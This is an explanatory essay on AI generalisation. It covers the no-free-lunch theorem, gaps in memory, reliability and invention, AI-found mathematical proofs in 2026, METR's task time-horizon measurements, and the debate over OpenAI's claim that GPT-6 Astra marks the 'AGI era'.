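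Suppose that a learner knows the answers to every input except two, called X and Y. It predicts "yes" for X and "no" for Y. The training data are compatible with four possibilities:

| Right answer for X | Right answer for Y | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---:|
| Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Yes | No | 2 |
| No | Yes | 0 |
| No | No | 1 |

The average is one correct prediction out of two. Any other pair of predictions has the same average, and so does tossing a coin. A sophisticated algorithm does no better, because for every world in which its guess about X is right, there is an equally weighted world in which it is wrong.

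Neither people nor machines can learn about unseen inputs without assuming that some answers are more likely than others. So "general" can only mean general over some range of problems, as Chollet argued.

The theorem is compatible with broad intelligence because it averages over all possible assignments equally, and nearly all of them have no pattern. Fewer than one in 1,000 can be produced by a program more than ten bits shorter than the full list of its answers. The real world is much more regular, and a learner that prefers simple patterns can exploit that regularity in many fields at once. Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence includes this preference by giving simple environments more weight. The theorem therefore rules out learning without assumptions, but it doesn't settle how many fields one good set of assumptions can cover.

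### Memory, reliability and invention

Some critics accept that generalisation matters but consider another gap more important. Memory is arguably a separate ability. In *Continual-ARC*, stored programs saved a great deal of effort on familiar rules but did not clearly help with unseen tasks, so a system can improve at remembering without improving at generalising. The reverse is also possible, since a person with severe amnesia may still reason well about a new puzzle. An AI that could master any task but forgot it overnight would be of limited use as an employee.

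Reliability is also partly separate from generalisation. Suppose a job has 100 steps, all of a familiar kind, and one wrong step ruins the result. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 37% of such jobs, and at 99.9% it completes 90%. Better generalisation would not necessarily help, because nothing in the job is new. However, many failures that look like carelessness come from small unfamiliar details. Marcus's worry about robustness covers both these failures and errors on familiar steps.

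ARC Prize now stresses the gap in invention. According to Bauschard, Mike Knoop argues that Astra can make sense of an unfamiliar environment and pursue goals in it, but has not been shown to create the concepts and research programmes that define a new field. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested testing whether a system trained only on what people knew in 1910 could develop general relativity by itself. This would require extreme generalisation, because the theory went far beyond the physics of the time. The system would also have to choose a question that few people then thought urgent, an ability that puzzles and games with fixed goals do not test.

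A public bet shows that even Marcus, a leading sceptic, does not treat generalisation as the only obstacle to general intelligence. At the end of 2024, he and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, agreed on ten tasks to judge where AI stands at the end of 2027. gleem's *On Progress Toward AGI* reproduces the list. One task, mastering the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, tests generalisation. Writing legal briefs without invented cases and 10,000 lines of code without bugs mainly tests reliability, while writing Oscar-level screenplays and making Nobel-level discoveries require invention. In September 2026 Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten.

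### The proofs of 2026

AI systems solved several famous mathematical problems in 2026, and these results are relevant to the claim that models fail outside the contexts their training covers. On September 8, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. A month later, the company released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the answers to hard problems. Dana Moshkovitz, a theorist who had worked on that conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction, as Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026).

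No model could have memorised these proofs, because none existed beforehand. That rules out the simplest version of the coverage explanation, in which a model only repeats or lightly rearranges its training data. If Moshkovitz is right, the proofs also refute the claim that AI cannot invent anything. The case is less clear for Navier–Stokes. Mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen.

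A more careful version of the coverage explanation is still plausible. Mathematics has a vast literature and its results can be checked exactly, and Chollet and colleagues expected automation to succeed under these two conditions. A model that has learned thousands of proof methods may combine them in a new way, or even find a new method, while still working in the field its training covers best.

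Exact checking helps during the search for an answer as well as in training. As an invented example, suppose each of 10,000 agents has a one-in-1,000 chance of finding a correct proof. About ten will succeed, and a proof checker can identify them. If the same agents each drafted an economic policy, they might also produce ten excellent drafts, but nobody could use them because there would be no quick way to tell them from the 9,990 poor ones.

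Checking answers is not enough on its own, though. By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's Fable model had shown that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. Terence Tao observed in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that anyone can verify the counterexample extremely quickly, but that brute force would have been very unlikely to find it. The model must have narrowed the search considerably, on a question whose answer nobody knew. These results are good evidence of far-reaching generalisation within mathematics, but much weaker evidence about fields where neither the model nor its developers can tell a good answer from a bad one.

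### Longer tasks

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI, tracks progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. For each model, it then fits a curve relating the chance of success to human working time. The model's 50% time horizon is the human working time at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. The horizon measures how hard tasks are for people, and the model may take much less time to complete them.

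In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 20, 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported that public models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The best time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. They estimate that time horizons double every 3.6 months, roughly a tenfold increase each year.

The trend in AI time horizons is more certain than the individual estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) studied 26 AI systems on 228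 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes hardly differed in difficulty for AI. Increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

A long task, such as a 27-hour programming task, may consist entirely of familiar kinds of work, and METR does not measure how far its tasks are from a model's training data. But long tasks still require some adaptation. METR's typical multi-hour task is debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes new problems, and no training example will contain that exact sequence. A model that continues for the equivalent of several working days must respond sensibly to many situations it has not encountered before.

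METR describes its tasks as "cleaner" than real work: they are self-contained and well specified, and a program can score them. The human completion times are those of someone new to the project, such as a contractor, so a long horizon does not mean a model can replace an experienced employee for the same number of hours. METR's earlier studies found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their success rates fell substantially when people judged the whole result instead of running automatic tests.

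Data from inside AI companies also suggest a large gap. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the companies' internal horizons for 80% success with estimates that convert a model's general test scores into METR's units. The estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. METR did not measure the estimated horizons directly, and the companies' tasks differ from METR's, so the ratios cannot show how much of the gap comes from poor generalisation. An unfamiliar codebase, vague instructions and missing background could each shorten the horizon.

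Kinniment and colleagues also tested work that is hard to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's researchers found useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One might expect a strong programmer with sound general judgement to produce at least one useful evaluation, so the models' failure to do so supports Sutskever's comparison of them to an over-practised student.

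Todd replies that being worse at such tasks is different from failing to improve at them. In the LMCA test, models score more than a thousand conceptual arguments, and researchers compare these scores with experts' scores. If the trend since 2023 continued, models would reach the experts' level in the first half of 2028. GPT-5.4 completed none of a set of realistic legal tasks in March 2026, and GPT-6.2 completed about 16% of them by November.

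This is good evidence that progress is not confined to mathematics and code, but it doesn't establish the cause. Models may have become better at applying what they learn on checkable tasks, or developers may have added legal and philosophical material to the training. Either would produce the same rising line, but only the first would be an improvement in generalisation. To separate them, researchers would need to train a model on checkable tasks alone and measure its progress on other tasks. Yin and colleagues did this with small models and found that training on mathematics helped greatly with code, partly with conversation and not at all with science.

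### "Welcome to the AGI era"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Brockman said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. He expected that in a few years people would date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. Jensen Huang, chief executive of OpenAI's chip supplier Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived.

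Brockman pointed to Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 and to its skill at operating a computer, including filling in forms and working through spreadsheets very quickly. The score, which reflects success in unfamiliar games, is relevant if AGI means learning new things efficiently, but it is not enough because it does not account for how much Astra had learned beforehand. Computer use is relevant if AGI means doing paid work, though a product demonstration cannot show that a system outperforms people at most jobs. When Epoch AI tried Astra's successor on Epoch's daily work in November, the model did not meet the standard for an employee.

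Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age he was confident that Astra would fail at some trivial things an eight-year-old can do. He is probably right, but such failures would rule out general intelligence only under definitions that demand consistency. Hassabis's definition does, because he wants a system with the full range of human abilities and no strange weaknesses. A system could fail at children's puzzles and still qualify under OpenAI's charter. Walsh's other objection, which applies to more definitions, is that ARC-AGI-3 measures how efficiently a system adapts, which is one part of human intelligence, and that there may never be a single test for the whole.

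Johnson goes further and argues that no one can establish that Astra is an AGI, because the term has no stable definition. She asks which humans a system must be smarter than, at what, and with which tools. Her objection applies equally to the claim that Astra is not an AGI. It does not affect narrower questions, such as how many examples Astra needs to learn a new procedure or how often it fails when the procedure changes.

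OpenAI's leaders disagree about how much the label "AGI" matters. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", while suggesting that it was "sort of" here or at least close. Walsh replied that the term is more relevant to a company that has to keep raising money. OpenAI's agreements once included a trigger tied to AGI, but Brockman acknowledged that it no longer exists. Bauschard reports that Brockman now describes AGI as more of a mission or spiritual concept.
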